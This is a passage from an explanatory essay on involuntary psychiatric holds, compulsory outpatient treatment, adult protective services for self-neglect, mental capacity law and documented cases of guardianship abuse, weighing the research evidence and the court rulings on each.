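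The weakest part of the study is the small number of deaths. DeBoer argues that with outcomes this rare, random variation can look like a large effect. Welle replies that if the sample were too small, the results would not be statistically significant, but a small study that does reach significance tends to exaggerate the size of the effect. The researchers reran their estimates in 19 ways. The increase in violent-crime charges remained significant every time, although twice only at a looser level. The increase in deaths stopped being significant in three of the 19, including the one that counted deaths whether or not the person had first been charged with a crime. The baseline rates are also rough estimates. The same method puts the rate of natural deaths among released patients slightly below zero after five months, which is impossible. The evidence therefore doesn't support a figure as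 precise as "nearly doubles."

A commenter on the bank's blog noticed that charges for violent and non-violent crimes combined did not rise significantly. The estimated increase was 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 for violent crime alone. The researchers replied that they focused on violence because the law focuses on it. They also conceded that they did not know when patients left the hospital and had too few cases to compare subgroups.

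Even with these limitations, it seems unlikely that the study missed a large benefit for judgment-call patients. Random noise could easily make a small harm look like a doubling of risk, but noise alone is very unlikely to make a substantial protective effect look like a significant harm on two separate measures. There is stronger evidence that these holds fail to protect people than that they cause deaths.

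This undercuts the break-even case for holding someone on a small probability of disaster. If a hold doesn't lower the risk for a borderline patient, then holding that patient for safety isn't worthwhile, however heavily a doctor weighs death against lost liberty. Aftab concludes that when some clinicians would hold a person and others would not, it is better to send the person home. American clinicians learn instead to admit when in doubt. Aftab's rule is hard to follow for a doctor alone in an emergency department at night, who doesn't know what the others would do. North Carolina's requirement that two doctors agree might help, if the second gives an independent opinion.

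### Patients the study can't speak for

The estimates don't cover people whom every doctor would hold, as deBoer rightly insists. He names people who killed strangers or relatives after someone had failed to commit them, and a New York woman who froze to death in a cardboard box during the lengthy commitment process. Welle accepts that some of these deaths might have been prevented and that holds may help a great deal in clear-cut cases. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, warn against concluding that all holds do more harm than good, but they do conclude that the county overuses holds.

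Some evidence supports the view that the clear cases are different. Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, studied nearly 200,000 American veterans who came to hospital with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. On average, admission made no difference to the risk of another attempt over the next year, but it was associated with a lower risk for people who had made an attempt within the past day. Many of the admissions were voluntary. The researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the people admitted and those sent home, but hidden differences could still explain part of the result. A California study of people who had harmed themselves, which Emanuel and colleagues cite, also adjusted for known differences and found no clear evidence that hospitalisation reduces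 suicide.

DeBoer adds that politicians don't legislate for borderline patients, so a result about them is a poor guide to policy. The researchers have the better argument here, because the law in every state already covers the clear cases, and a wider law mostly adds people about whom doctors would have hesitated. But the people a new law brings in may not resemble the people in Pittsburgh. Only 3% of the Allegheny sample had stayed in a homeless shelter in the previous year, and 56% had held a job. The study therefore provides little evidence about the people sleeping on the street whom recent policies in New York and Washington target. It also doesn't show what would happen in a place where doctors hold far fewer than 78% of the people they evaluate. Borderline patients there would be sicker on average, and a hold might help them.

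### How a hold might do harm

The researchers looked for the cause in their other records. In the three months after an evaluation, a hold reduced judgment-call patients' earnings by an estimated $1,128. People who are held rarely get the chance to call their employer first, and people who miss a week of work without explanation often lose their jobs. Among people who hadn't used a homeless shelter in the past year, a hold also raised the chance of entering one in the first month by 1.5 percentage points, on a base of 1.2%. By the third month, the increase was no longer significant. Relatives may not want to take back someone a doctor has officially called dangerous, and the person may not want to live with whoever reported them.

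These effects are plausible but too uncertain to explain much of the harm. The county had earnings records for fewer than half the sample. Similar patients who went home earned an average of $1,253 in the same quarter, counting those without jobs, so the estimate implies that a hold cut earnings by about 90%, although employment fell by a much smaller and statistically insignificant amount. Earnings did not appear to drop among people held for five days or less, but deaths still rose, so lost work can't easily explain those deaths. Lost work also fits poorly with the pattern of crime, since earlier research links job loss more firmly to theft than to violence.

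Another possibility is that some patients used drugs before the hold, lost their tolerance on the ward and then took their old dose. That should produce a burst of deaths straight after release, but the gap in Allegheny widened over several months. Deaths also rose among people with no diagnosis of addiction. The researchers don't find the explanation compelling, although there were too few deaths to rule it out.

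A short hold is meant to stabilise someone and connect them with longer care, since five days is too short to treat most psychiatric illness. Perhaps the most useful finding is that, among judgment-call patients on Medicaid, a hold had no detectable effect on whether people attended outpatient care, had a case manager or joined the intensive community service. Patients prescribed antipsychotic drugs had filled prescriptions covering only 26% of the days in the month before the evaluation, and a hold did not improve this. The estimates suggested fewer refills afterwards, though they were far from statistically significant. Welle would like other researchers to investigate this, because people who had no say over the drugs they received in hospital might well stop taking them at home.

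To test whether the evaluation itself, including the police car and handcuffs, causes the harm, the researchers repeated the analysis with the government delegates who answer the telephone line. Some delegates approve 73% of calls and others 95%. Being sent for an evaluation had no significant effect on deaths or charges, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable harm.

### Compulsory treatment outside hospital

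If the problem with holds is that people leave without lasting care, a court could order that care. Under compulsory outpatient treatment, a person lives at home but must keep appointments and usually take medication. In most American states nobody may force them to take it at home, but someone who refuses risks being taken back to hospital for an evaluation. Researchers have run randomised trials of compulsory outpatient treatment by randomly excusing some people from an order that a court or hospital was ready to impose.

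Swartz, Swanson and colleagues (1999), in *Can Involuntary Outpatient Commitment Reduce Hospital Recidivism?*, recruited 264 patients who were about to leave hospitals in North Carolina under outpatient orders. They released about half, chosen at random, from the order and offered both groups a case manager. Over the next year the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they returned to hospital. However, people whose orders lasted beyond the initial period had about 57% fewer readmissions than people with no order. Supporters of these laws often cite that figure, but courts decided whose orders to renew, so the people with long orders may have differed from the rest to begin with. The trial also did not randomize people with a recent history of serious violence, because the researchers thought it unsafe to release them from their orders.

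A New York trial had a similar result. *Assessing the New York City Involuntary Outpatient Commitment Pilot Program* (Steadman, Gounis and colleagues, 2001) reports on 142 people leaving Bellevue Hospital who all received an improved package of services. About half were also placed under a court order, which made no significant difference to readmissions or arrests over eleven months. The trial was small, and the police did little to bring back people who ignored their orders, so it mostly tested unenforced orders. It still suggests that good services achieved about as much without a court order.

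England's trial tested a stronger form of compulsion. Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community Treatment Orders for Patients with Psychosis (OCTET)*, followed 333 patients leaving hospital after compulsory treatment. Half received a community treatment order, which lets a doctor recall the patient to hospital. The others went home on an older form of supervised leave that usually ends much sooner. The typical patient spent 183 days under compulsion in the first group and 8 in the second. Within a year, 36% of each group were back in hospital. Critics object that the comparison group was also under some compulsion, and that psychiatrists may have kept out of the trial the patients they thought most needed an order. Both points are fair, but if the orders worked well, six months of compulsion ought to have produced some gain over a week of it.

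The best evidence of benefit comes from New York State, which introduced court-ordered outpatient treatment under Kendra's Law in 1999 and increased funding for services at the same time. *Assessing Outcomes for Consumers in New York's Assisted Outpatient Treatment Program* (Swartz, Wilder and colleagues, 2010) found that people were about a quarter less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital during their first six months under an order, and less likely still if the court renewed it. The study was not a randomised trial, and because the orders gave people priority for intensive services, it could not fully separate the effect of the court order from the effect of the services. A state might get the same result by funding more services without court orders.

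The Cochrane review *Compulsory Community and Involuntary Outpatient Treatment for People with Severe Mental Disorders* (Kisely, Campbell and O'Reilly, 2017) pooled the three trials and found no clear difference in readmissions, social functioning or quality of life. People under orders were less often victims of crime, but this result comes from the North Carolina trial alone. The three trials included only about 750 people, far too few to show whether compulsory outpatient treatment prevents suicide or homicide, the events that usually lead legislators to adopt it.

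Allegheny County is now trying a voluntary approach. The researchers, the county and two local health providers are running a randomised trial in which patients on long-acting antipsychotic injections receive money for returning for their next dose. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds the trial, says that similar payments helped people keep up their injections in studies in Britain and the Netherlands. The team hopes that steadier medication will lead to fewer crises and therefore fewer holds, and expects to finish the trial by 2029.

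## When may the state step in on adults who neglect themselves?

A 78-year-old man lives alone in a house with holes in the roof, no working heating and a hallway full of old newspapers. He has a leg ulcer that he won't let anyone treat. Because he threatens nobody and doesn't want to die, a doctor would struggle to justify an emergency psychiatric hold, and a few days on a ward wouldn't fix his living conditions. American states mostly handle cases like his through adult protective services, the public agencies that investigate the abuse, neglect and exploitation of older and disabled adults.

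These agencies call his situation self-neglect. In the national statistics, the term covers people who cannot perform essential self-care, such as getting food, shelter or medical care or managing their money, because of an impairment or diminished capacity. It also covers hoarding. *An Overview of APS Self-Neglect Cases Using NAMRS Data* (2024), a briefing from APS TARC, the federally funded centre that advises the agencies, criticises the term because the cause is often a breakdown in help from relatives or services. According to ADvancing States' *Self Neglect Issue Brief* (2024), some states still treat the person as their own perpetrator, while others are starting to record only whether the person needs protective services.

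The first federal rule for these agencies, the Federal Register's *Adult Protective Services Functions and Grants Programs* (2024), is stricter. In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, the person's inability must create "a serious risk of imminent harm". States have until May 2028 to comply. Both definitions require inability, so neither covers a man who could clean his kitchen but chooses not to. Grave disability, the ground for commitment, describes many of the same failures but requires a mental disorder.

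### From a report to a refusal

Suppose a neighbour calls the state's hotline about the man. Staff first check whether he qualifies, based on his age, any disability and where he lives. A caseworker then visits, usually within a day, and looks at his health, his money, the state of the house and who helps him. The caseworker may offer a home help, a nurse or someone to coordinate his care. The Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026) explains that he can refuse all of this unless a court decides that he is unable to make sound decisions about his own health and safety. If the caseworker thinks he is unable to make those decisions, the agency can ask a court to order services or, as a last step, to appoint a guardian.

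The latest national figures, for the year to September 2023, come from the *Adult Maltreatment Data Report 2023*, an annual count by the federal Administration for Community Living. Adult protective services agencies received about 1.53 million reports of all kinds and accepted 58% for investigation. They confirmed self-neglect in 197,956 cases, more than four times as many as for financial exploitation, the next most common type. A person investigated twice in the year counts twice.

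Caseworkers confirmed 46% of self-neglect allegations and rejected 34%. Self-neglect was the only type of allegation they confirmed more often than they rejected, perhaps because they can see a rotting floor, whereas abuse cases often rest on conflicting accounts. Two-thirds of the agencies need only find an allegation more likely true than not, and six have no defined standard of evidence. A confirmed finding by itself only lets the agency offer help, but these standards would be alarming if it authorised confinement.

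The national totals depend heavily on state practice. In the previous year's data, self-neglecting adults made up 20% of clients in one state and 88% in another, and APS TARC warns that Texas investigates so many cases that it strongly influences the data.

For 2023, agencies in 32 states reported how about 120,000 confirmed self-neglect cases ended.

| How the case ended | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency finished its investigation and a protective services case | 46.6% |
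| The agency finished only its investigation | 36.8% |
| The person refused the investigation or stopped the services | 5.6% |
| The person died | 2.8% |
| Other, incomplete or unknown | 8.2% |

The third row probably understates how often people refuse help, because someone who lets the caseworker in, answers every question and then turns down each offer could easily be counted in the second row. The roughly 3,400 deaths include deaths from any cause, so they don't show how many people would have lived if they had accepted help or been forced to accept it.

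Few cases seem to lead to guardianship. APS TARC found that most confirmed victims of all kinds of maltreatment had no substitute decision-maker when the investigation began, and that the share had hardly changed when it closed. However, only 14 states supplied this information, and a court may appoint a guardian after the agency closes the case.

### Who is able to refuse

Whether the state may step in depends on whether the adult can make the decision in question. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out the test more clearly than most laws. It presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and it does not allow anyone to treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. To find that someone lacks capacity, an assessor must show that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to do at least one of these things: understand the relevant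 information, remember it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a person might be unable to manage their savings and still be entitled to refuse medical treatment.

Without the rule about unwise decisions, the test would be circular. A doctor who thinks that only a confused person would refuse treatment could cite the refusal as proof of confusion, and the man could then decide for himself only when he agreed with the doctor. The rule protects his choices about himself. If rats from his house invade the house next door, the council may be able to clear them out under public health law to protect the neighbours, however well he reasons.

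The hardest cases involve people who reason well in an interview but fail in daily life. The man with the ulcer explains that it could become infected and that he might lose the leg. He agrees that a nurse should come on Tuesday and promises to let her in, but three Tuesdays in a row he doesn't open the door. Damage to the frontal lobes, for instance from a head injury, heavy drinking or some kinds of dementia, can leave a person able to describe a sensible plan but unable to start it or carry it through. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox. An assessor who only talks to the man will probably conclude that he has capacity.

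The Act doesn't mention the ability to act on a decision, which practitioners call executive capacity. Assessors usually consider it under the words "use or weigh", reasoning that someone who cannot call on information when he needs it cannot use it. Some American geriatricians test executive capacity by asking patients to demonstrate a task, such as paying a bill or changing a dressing, as well as explain it.

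Comparing what people say with what they do can reveal incapacity that an interview misses, but it can also flag people who are able to decide for themselves. A woman with severe arthritis might be unable to change her dressing but able to decide who should do it. Healthy people often promise to give up smoking and don't, and the protection for unwise decisions would mean little if a broken promise proved incapacity. The assessor therefore needs evidence that an impairment causes the gap between the person's words and actions. It helps to point out the gap and listen to the answer. Someone who says "I changed my mind, I can't stand strangers in the house" has made a decision. Someone who insists that the nurse came every week when she didn't probably isn't weighing the facts.

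### Catherine Lake and the less restrictive alternative

If the man does lack capacity, the state still has to decide how far to go. In the United States, the idea that it must look for something milder than confinement entered commitment law mainly through *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

In September 1962 a policeman found Catherine Lake, aged sixty, wandering in the city. Psychiatrists diagnosed a brain disease associated with ageing, and a court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a large public mental hospital. She had a poor memory and sometimes didn't know where she was. She once left the hospital for about 32 hours but thought she had been away for only a few. She came back with a minor injury, which she blamed on boys who had chased her. A psychiatrist testified that she was no danger to others and wouldn't hurt herself on purpose.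 He said she needed "attention" but not constant medical supervision, and he would not object to a nursing home. Her husband and sister wanted her back, but the trial judge found that they could neither look after her nor pay someone who could. The judge refused to release her and told her she could apply again if she found somewhere else to go.

The appeals court thought that he had put the burden on the wrong side, because Mrs Lake had no means of finding out what services existed and the government did. A new law for the District of Columbia also allowed judges to order any "alternative course of treatment" in place of hospital. Chief Judge David Bazelon, writing for the majority, held that restrictions imposed only for a person's own safety "should not go beyond what is necessary for their protection". He sent the case back with a list of alternatives to consider, including a visiting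 nurse, day care, foster care, welfare payments to fund private care, and an identification card so that the police could take her home when she got lost. Judge Skelly Wright would have gone further, because he thought the evidence justified some kind of care but not full-time confinement.

Warren Burger, who would later write the Supreme Court's opinion in *Addington*, dissented. He wrote that Mrs Lake had asked to be freed, and that neither she nor her lawyers had asked for alternatives to be explored. He added that courts were not social agencies and that nobody had yet identified a place that would take her. He also suspected that the majority objected mostly to the words "mental institution". He thought few people would complain if she received the same care in a home with a name like Columbia Rest Haven, although she would be no freer there.

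Burger was right that a milder name doesn't make a place less restrictive, and about the practical difficulty. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), Judge Leonard Walsh of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who had earlier refused to release Mrs Lake, reconsidered the question. He found no suitable alternative, and she stayed at Saint Elizabeths. The duty to search for an alternative has little effect if no one has funded one.

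Even so, the principle spread. In *Covington v. Harris* (1969), the same appeals court applied it inside the hospital, to a patient who wanted to leave a maximum-security ward for a less restrictive one. The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone acting for a person without capacity to consider whether a less restrictive course would serve the purpose. The 2024 federal rule for protective services also covers less restrictive alternatives (Virginia Department for Aging and Rehabilitative Services, 2025).

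### How much risk to leave

An identification card would have left Mrs Lake free to wander into traffic. Anyone who chooses a milder measure accepts some danger, and the best-known argument for doing so is *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972). Perske, who directed an association in Omaha for children with intellectual disabilities, had toured services in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm he learned of youth clubs that gave full membership only to disabled people who could find their own way to the clubroom. The leaders sometimes took members to an unfamiliar part of the city and left them to get home alone. In a workshop in Örebro, deaf young men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Their foreman taught them to watch for signs that a machine was about to break, since they couldn't hear it.

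Perske argued that overprotection stunts people and lowers them in the eyes of others. At one American institution, a ten-year-old boy wandered into freezing woods, and the staff called in off-duty colleagues to search. Two teenage residents had to ask permission to help, and they were the ones who found him. Perske's essay ends with the claim that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". In *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk* (2022), the bioethicist Rosemarie Garland-Thomson is uncomfortable with his vocabulary but adopts his way of thinking about risk.

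His evidence is anecdotes from his travels, and he counted no injuries, so a reader can't tell how much harm the new freedom did. He also asked for a "fair and prudent" share of risk, with training and staff who stepped back gradually. In his examples the risk brought some benefit, such as a job or a way to get around the city, whereas leaving an ulcer untreated brings none. But a man who refuses to leave a cold house may benefit from the risk he takes, because he keeps his home, his habits and his neighbours.

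The English judge James Munby made a similar point in *Local Authority X v MM* (2007). The local authority wanted to restrict a woman's contact with her long-term partner. She had schizophrenia and a learning disability, and Munby accepted that she could not make some of the decisions herself, including where to live. He still asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" He was writing about someone who had lost the right to decide, and her happiness still counted when others decided for her. The remark therefore supports more than the right to make unwise choices, which people often quote it to defend.

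### The Benjamin Rose experiment

All of this assumes that stepping in at least makes people safer, and an early experiment cast doubt on that. *A research and demonstration project of protective services* (Blenkner, Bloom and Nielsen, 1971) reported on a trial by the Benjamin Rose Institute, a Cleveland organisation for older people. The researchers recruited about 160 people aged 60 or over who lived outside institutions and could no longer look after themselves properly, and randomly assigned about half of them to a year of intensive help. Experienced social workers could do or arrange almost anything these clients needed, including medical care, money, help at home and a place in an institution. The others got whatever the city's agencies normally provided.

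More people in the group with intensive help entered institutions, and more of them died. The extra admissions are easy to explain, because a social worker who visits often will notice dangers that nobody else sees, and a care home is an obvious remedy. The deaths are more troubling. A move can be hard on a frail person, so the help itself may have done harm.

Researchers who later reanalysed the data disputed that reading. They argued that the group given intensive help had, by chance, started out in worse condition, and that after adjusting for this there was no good evidence that the service had raised the death rate. The size of the trial makes this believable. If one in five people in each group would have died within the year anyway, chance alone would produce a gap of six percentage points or more, in either direction, in about a third of such trials. The experiment can't show that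 protective services kill people, but it should still worry anyone who takes their benefits for granted, because it didn't show that an unusually generous service kept people alive or at home.

Randomised trials of protective services are still rare. Agencies more often track whether the same person is reported again. In the 2023 data, 41% of confirmed self-neglect victims had an earlier report, 48% had none, and the agencies didn't know about the rest. This is a poor measure of whether help works, because a second report may mean that the help failed or that a neighbour has learned whom to call. The Administration for Community Living says that no level of repeat reports is right or wrong. APS TARC found that the share of self-neglect clients with a case manager rose from 11% at the start of an investigation to 28% at its close, while the share with practical help at home rose only from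 9.6% to 13.3%. The states that supplied the two sets of figures were not all the same.

A newer programme in Maine called RISE tries to change how people respond to an offer of help. Its advocates use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Patricia Kimball, who directs the Elder Abuse Institute of Maine and has co-written research on RISE, told a reporter that people who neglect themselves often don't see themselves as victims (article reposted by NASGA, a campaign group against guardianship abuse, 2024). The programme's 2023 evaluation, listed in Syfrah's copy of a trial registry entry, measured repeat investigations. Even a large fall in those would not show whether people lived longer or stayed at home, the outcomes that mattered in Cleveland.

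### When people die after saying no

Some people die after an agency has accepted their refusal of help, and critics of a hands-off approach see these deaths as the strongest argument for more compulsion. English law requires local safeguarding boards to review the death of an adult with care needs if abuse or neglect was involved and agencies might have worked together better. Many of these reviews concern self-neglect.

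They tend to find similar failures. Staff record that the person "has capacity" or has made a "lifestyle choice" without assessing whether the person could make the decision in question. The nurse knows about the infected leg and the landlord knows that the heating is off, but neither tells the other. An agency closes the case after three unanswered letters, even though unopened letters were part of the problem.

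Reviewers usually recommend that staff assess capacity for each important decision, record their reasons, and reassess when the person's health gets worse. They also want staff to compare what people say with what they do, meet other agencies early, take legal advice and keep visiting. Most of this requires no new power to override people, but staff do need to treat a refusal as applying only to that offer on that day. A man who won't consider a care home might accept a heater, and after a month of visits about it he might let someone look at his leg.

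Because these reviews begin with a death, they have the same limits as Treffert's cases. Nobody writes a review of someone who refused help and lived contentedly in a messy house, or of someone who died soon after moving into a care home they never wanted. The reviews are still good evidence that agencies gave up too early in particular cases.

Persistence is also expensive. In the United States, half of protective services cases of all kinds close within 43 days, which leaves little time to win anyone's trust. The Congressional Research Service estimates total spending on these agencies at $480 million in 2022. That is about $560 for each of the roughly 850,000 investigations they completed that year, and it had to cover the hotline, the investigation and any help that followed. Medicaid paid more than that for a single day of an involuntary hospital stay in Allegheny County.

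## How do guardians come to exploit the people they protect?

When protective services turn to a court as a last step, the court may appoint a guardian, whom it is then supposed to supervise. A dishonest guardian can profit if judges grant full powers quickly, let the guardian take fees from the protected person's money, and rarely review the case. April Parks, who ran a guardianship business in Las Vegas, benefited from these practices for years.

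### How April Parks found her clients

In 2013, Rudy and Rennie North were living in their own home, ten miles from their daughter, with a few hours of help a day. Parks knocked on the door, said she had a court order, and threatened to call the police if they didn't leave with her. They spent the next two years in an assisted living facility. The journalist Rachel Aviv, who investigated the case for The New Yorker, tells the story in On the Media's *Elderly People, Stripped of Their Rights*. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018), neither the couple nor their daughter had received any notice.

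This was possible because a judge may grant an emergency petition after hearing only one side. That power is useful when, for example, someone with dementia is about to sign over a house to a swindler, and a warning would only hurry the swindler along. The order is temporary and a hearing is supposed to follow, but by then the person may be living in a facility while the guardian controls the money. Aviv thought that judges in some counties had simply got used to approving petitions from the guardians they saw most often.

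Appointing guardians quickly also leaves the medical evidence untested. *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, includes an allegation that a 93-year-old Florida woman's grandson became her temporary guardian by claiming that she had terminal colon cancer. He then moved her to a hospice, where she died 12 days later from the effects of morphine. She had ulcerative colitis, which was not terminal.

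Parks advertised to lawyers who worked with older people and to rehabilitation centres to "generate client leads". A social worker could refer a patient who argued with staff, skipped medication or left bills unpaid. Doctors benefited too, because they could discuss treatment with Parks instead of a difficult patient. The county required only that guardians have no felony conviction and no bankruptcy in the past five years.

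### Full powers, paid by the hour

Once she had an order, Parks could decide where her clients lived, what treatment they had and what happened to their property. North says Parks moved the couple and soon afterward sold nearly all their possessions.

Judges can grant guardians less than full authority. Tom Berry, a former probate judge in Maine, told the Senate committee that he had granted no full guardianships in at least his last five years on the bench. He limited almost all his orders to housing, medical care and money. But those are the powers a dishonest guardian most wants, so an order like Berry's may protect a person's right to marry or vote without doing much to protect their savings.

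A professional guardian usually takes fees from the protected person's funds, with the court's approval. Aviv found that guardians in Las Vegas seemed to look for middle- and upper-middle-class clients, who could pay for longer. Parks, a professional guardian, charged for two hours when she had spent 15 minutes with someone. She also billed extra for home visits to deliver holiday gifts, according to the Associated Press (2018). The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada* (2016) describes court records showing that she paid herself thousands of dollars from clients' accounts without approval.

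The newspaper had exposed failures in the county's guardianship system in April 2015. A year later, Parks moved to Pennsylvania, leaving dozens of clients behind, and filed for bankruptcy. In 2017, a grand jury indicted her on 212 felony counts. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges* reports that prosecutors accused her and her business partner of stealing about $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016, an average of about $3,700 each. Parks often had 50 to 100 clients at a time, so overcharges too small to stand out in any one account could add up to a lot of money.

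The Norths lost $1,300 according to the charges, but more than $1 million according to Rudy North. His figure may be too high, but much of the gap exists because the charges covered false billing, while removing the Norths from their home and selling their belongings were the kind of decision a court had authorised Parks to make. Police had rarely investigated guardians before this case, because they saw complaints about them as a matter for the civil courts.

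Parks took a plea deal in November 2018. In January 2019, a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. Her business partner received seven to 18 years and her husband two to five. The court also ordered almost $560,000 in restitution, according to the Las Vegas Sun.

### Why complaints get nowhere

The protected person may be the first to know that a guardian is stealing, but is often not believed because a court has already found their judgment impaired. The guardian can dismiss the person's anger as agitation and an accusation of theft as paranoia.

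Some complaints against guardians are mistaken, because people with dementia often believe that someone has stolen things they have mislaid. Suppose that 5% of guardians steal, that 60% of their clients complain of theft, and that 30% of the clients of honest guardians do so as well. With these invented figures, a complaint raises the chance that the guardian is a thief only from 5% to 9.5%. A judge who dismissed every complaint would be right about nine times out of ten but would never catch a thief. It is better to read the bank statements, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on the client's memory.

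Relatives could support the complaint, but the guardian may control who visits. Herman Mesloh, who is blind, told Parks's sentencing court that he had been kept from his wife for six months. Barbara Ann Neely said that Parks cut her off from family and friends until she felt "buried alive" (both accounts from Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars*, 2019). When relatives did reach a courtroom in the cases Aviv studied, they were often dismissed in court records as being after their parents' money. Some relatives are, and a judge with a few minutes for each case can't easily tell which.

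Protected people have a hard time hiring a lawyer because the guardian holds their money and a court may doubt that someone judged incapable can choose one. Meanwhile, the guardian can usually ask the court to let the protected person's estate pay for defending the guardianship. In one Washington State case that GAO reviewed, a guardian hid a man's will and kept filing motions against his written wishes, which earned her $20,000 in legal fees.

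### Rebecca Fierle's orders not to resuscitate

A guardian can do great harm without taking any money. Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian in central Florida with hundreds of cases, filed a do-not-resuscitate order for Steven Stryker, a 75-year-old client. He had said several times that he wanted to live, according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Guardian Rebecca Fierle-Santoian arrested and charged* (2020). Stryker died in a Tampa hospital in May 2019. The staff followed the order and did not try to revive him.

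His daughter complained to the state. McKnight's Senior Living reported that Judge Janet Thorpe then revoked directives Fierle had filed in 98 other cases, or more broadly across her caseload, said that Fierle had "abused her power", and required court approval for any future directives. An annual financial report would not have revealed these directives. Few families knew that Fierle was also paid by AdventHealth, a hospital company. The Orange County comptroller reported that it had paid her nearly $4 million over about ten years for taking on its patients. A hospital saves money when a guardian agrees to move a patient elsewhere, so a guardian who depends on hospitals for work has a reason to please them.

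Police arrested Fierle in February 2020. WFTV credits the daughter's complaint with shaking up Florida's guardianship programme, and a state law that year required professional guardians to get court approval before signing such orders. Fierle's trial ended in a hung jury. She then pleaded no contest to neglect, and a judge accepted the plea deal in February 2023, according to ClickOrlando's *Judge accepts plea deal for Florida guardian accused of neglect* (2023). The prosecutor asked for jail and called the real crime "a loss of due process", according to FOX 13's *Legal guardian who pled guilty in elderly man's death sentenced*. The judge, who had received many letters calling Fierle a great person, sentenced her to four years of probation, according to ABC Action News' *Former guardian Rebecca Fierle sentenced to 4 years probation*.

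### Britney Spears and the choice of a lawyer

In February 2008, after two emergency psychiatric holds within a month, a Los Angeles court placed the singer Britney Spears, then 26, under a temporary conservatorship. Her father, Jamie Spears, and a lawyer took control of her affairs. She tried to hire her own lawyer, but the judge accepted a medical report that she wasn't capable of choosing one, and appointed someone else. The court made the conservatorship permanent that October.

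Over the next 13 years she released albums, toured, and performed for several years in Las Vegas. Her earnings paid her father, his lawyers and her own court-appointed lawyer. Her father received about $16,000 a month, plus a share of some of her performing income. Everyone she paid had a reason to keep the arrangement going, whether or not they acted on it. Her ability to work at that level should have raised doubts about whether she still needed a conservator for everything. Her supporters took it as evidence that she didn't, while her father said the conservatorship had rescued her from people who were exploiting her and had rebuilt her finances.

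In June 2021, Britney Spears told the court that the people in charge of her conservatorship had made her perform and take lithium against her will, and would not let her have a contraceptive device removed. The judge allowed her to choose a lawyer in July, suspended her father as conservator in September, and ended the conservatorship on 12 November 2021 without ordering a new psychiatric evaluation. It had lasted more than 13 years but ended four months after she got a lawyer of her own choice. Worldwide publicity must have helped, so few other people could expect the same speed. She and her father settled their remaining dispute over legal fees in April 2024, and no court has found that he stole from her. California changed its law in 2021 to let people under conservatorship choose their own lawyer even when their capacity is in doubt.

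### New York's missing supervision

Britney Spears had a fortune, but most of the people in the New York guardianships that ProPublica investigated in 2024 had little money and no relatives to help. One woman lived for years in apartments with rats, bedbugs and poor heating while the company appointed as her guardian took a monthly fee from her funds.

In New York, court examiners are supposed to catch exploitation by reviewing the annual reports that guardians file. But ProPublica counted 157 examiners for more than 17,000 people with guardians in New York City, about 110 for each examiner, and reviews sometimes came years late. An examiner who reads a report after three years may learn that a person's apartment had no heat only after the person has spent several winters there. After ProPublica's articles appeared, the state court system named a judge to coordinate guardianship cases statewide,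 and the attorney general's office began looking into guardianship companies.

A guardian can neglect clients without intending to steal from them. Guardians who have too many clients and earn a small fee from each make more money by visiting less.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO examined 20 cases from the previous 15 years in which a court or regulator had found a guardian at fault. The guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about $34,000 each. In six cases the court had appointed someone with a criminal record or serious money problems. In 12 the court failed to supervise the guardian afterwards, and in 11 courts and federal agencies didn't warn each other. For example, a guardian in Washington, D.C., went on receiving a client's Social Security payments for four years after the court learned that her secretary had been stealing.

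Courts missed some obvious signs of exploitation. A Colorado accountant who stole $2 million filed no interim financial reports for three years, and court examiners told the victim's family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the case. In Kansas, a social worker acted as one woman's guardian, therapist and landlord, which let him pay himself from her funds. He and his wife sexually abused residents of their group home for almost two decades, until children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. The judge said he was convinced that the home would otherwise still have been open.

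GAO also tested whether certification, a licence for guardians that 13 states then offered, keeps out unsuitable people. Investigators invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, and the other using a dead person's Social Security number. Both passed in all four states where they applied, which were Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. Nobody checked their credit history or qualifications, although one claimed to have worked at a firm that didn't exist. New York required a seven-hour course with no test. The investigators had deliberately avoided states that took fingerprints or required several days of training, so the results cover only the weaker programmes, not all 13.

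GAO warned that neither its cases nor its test was nationally representative. It chose cases of proven abuse, often with large losses, so it was bound to find failures of supervision. Its findings explain how abuse continues, but they can't show how often guardians become abusive.

### Nobody knows how common this is

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) collected hundreds of allegations of abuse by guardians, dated between 1990 and 2010, from 45 states and the District of Columbia, but could not determine whether such abuse was widespread. A second GAO report in 2016 again concluded that the extent was unknown (Gurnon, *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard*). For *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (2023), funded by the Justice Department, Teaster, Wood and colleagues interviewed and surveyed state court officials. At least 14 states could now readily count their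 guardianship cases, but none of the officials could report how many involved confirmed abuse. Most states don't track complaints in any database.

The Senate committee cites a 2014 survey in which 64% of courts had acted against at least one guardian for misconduct in the previous three years. This figure doesn't show what share of guardians misbehave, because a court that supervises thousands of them would almost certainly have acted against at least one. The committee's statement that most guardians are "selfless, dedicated individuals" is no better supported, though it is probably true.

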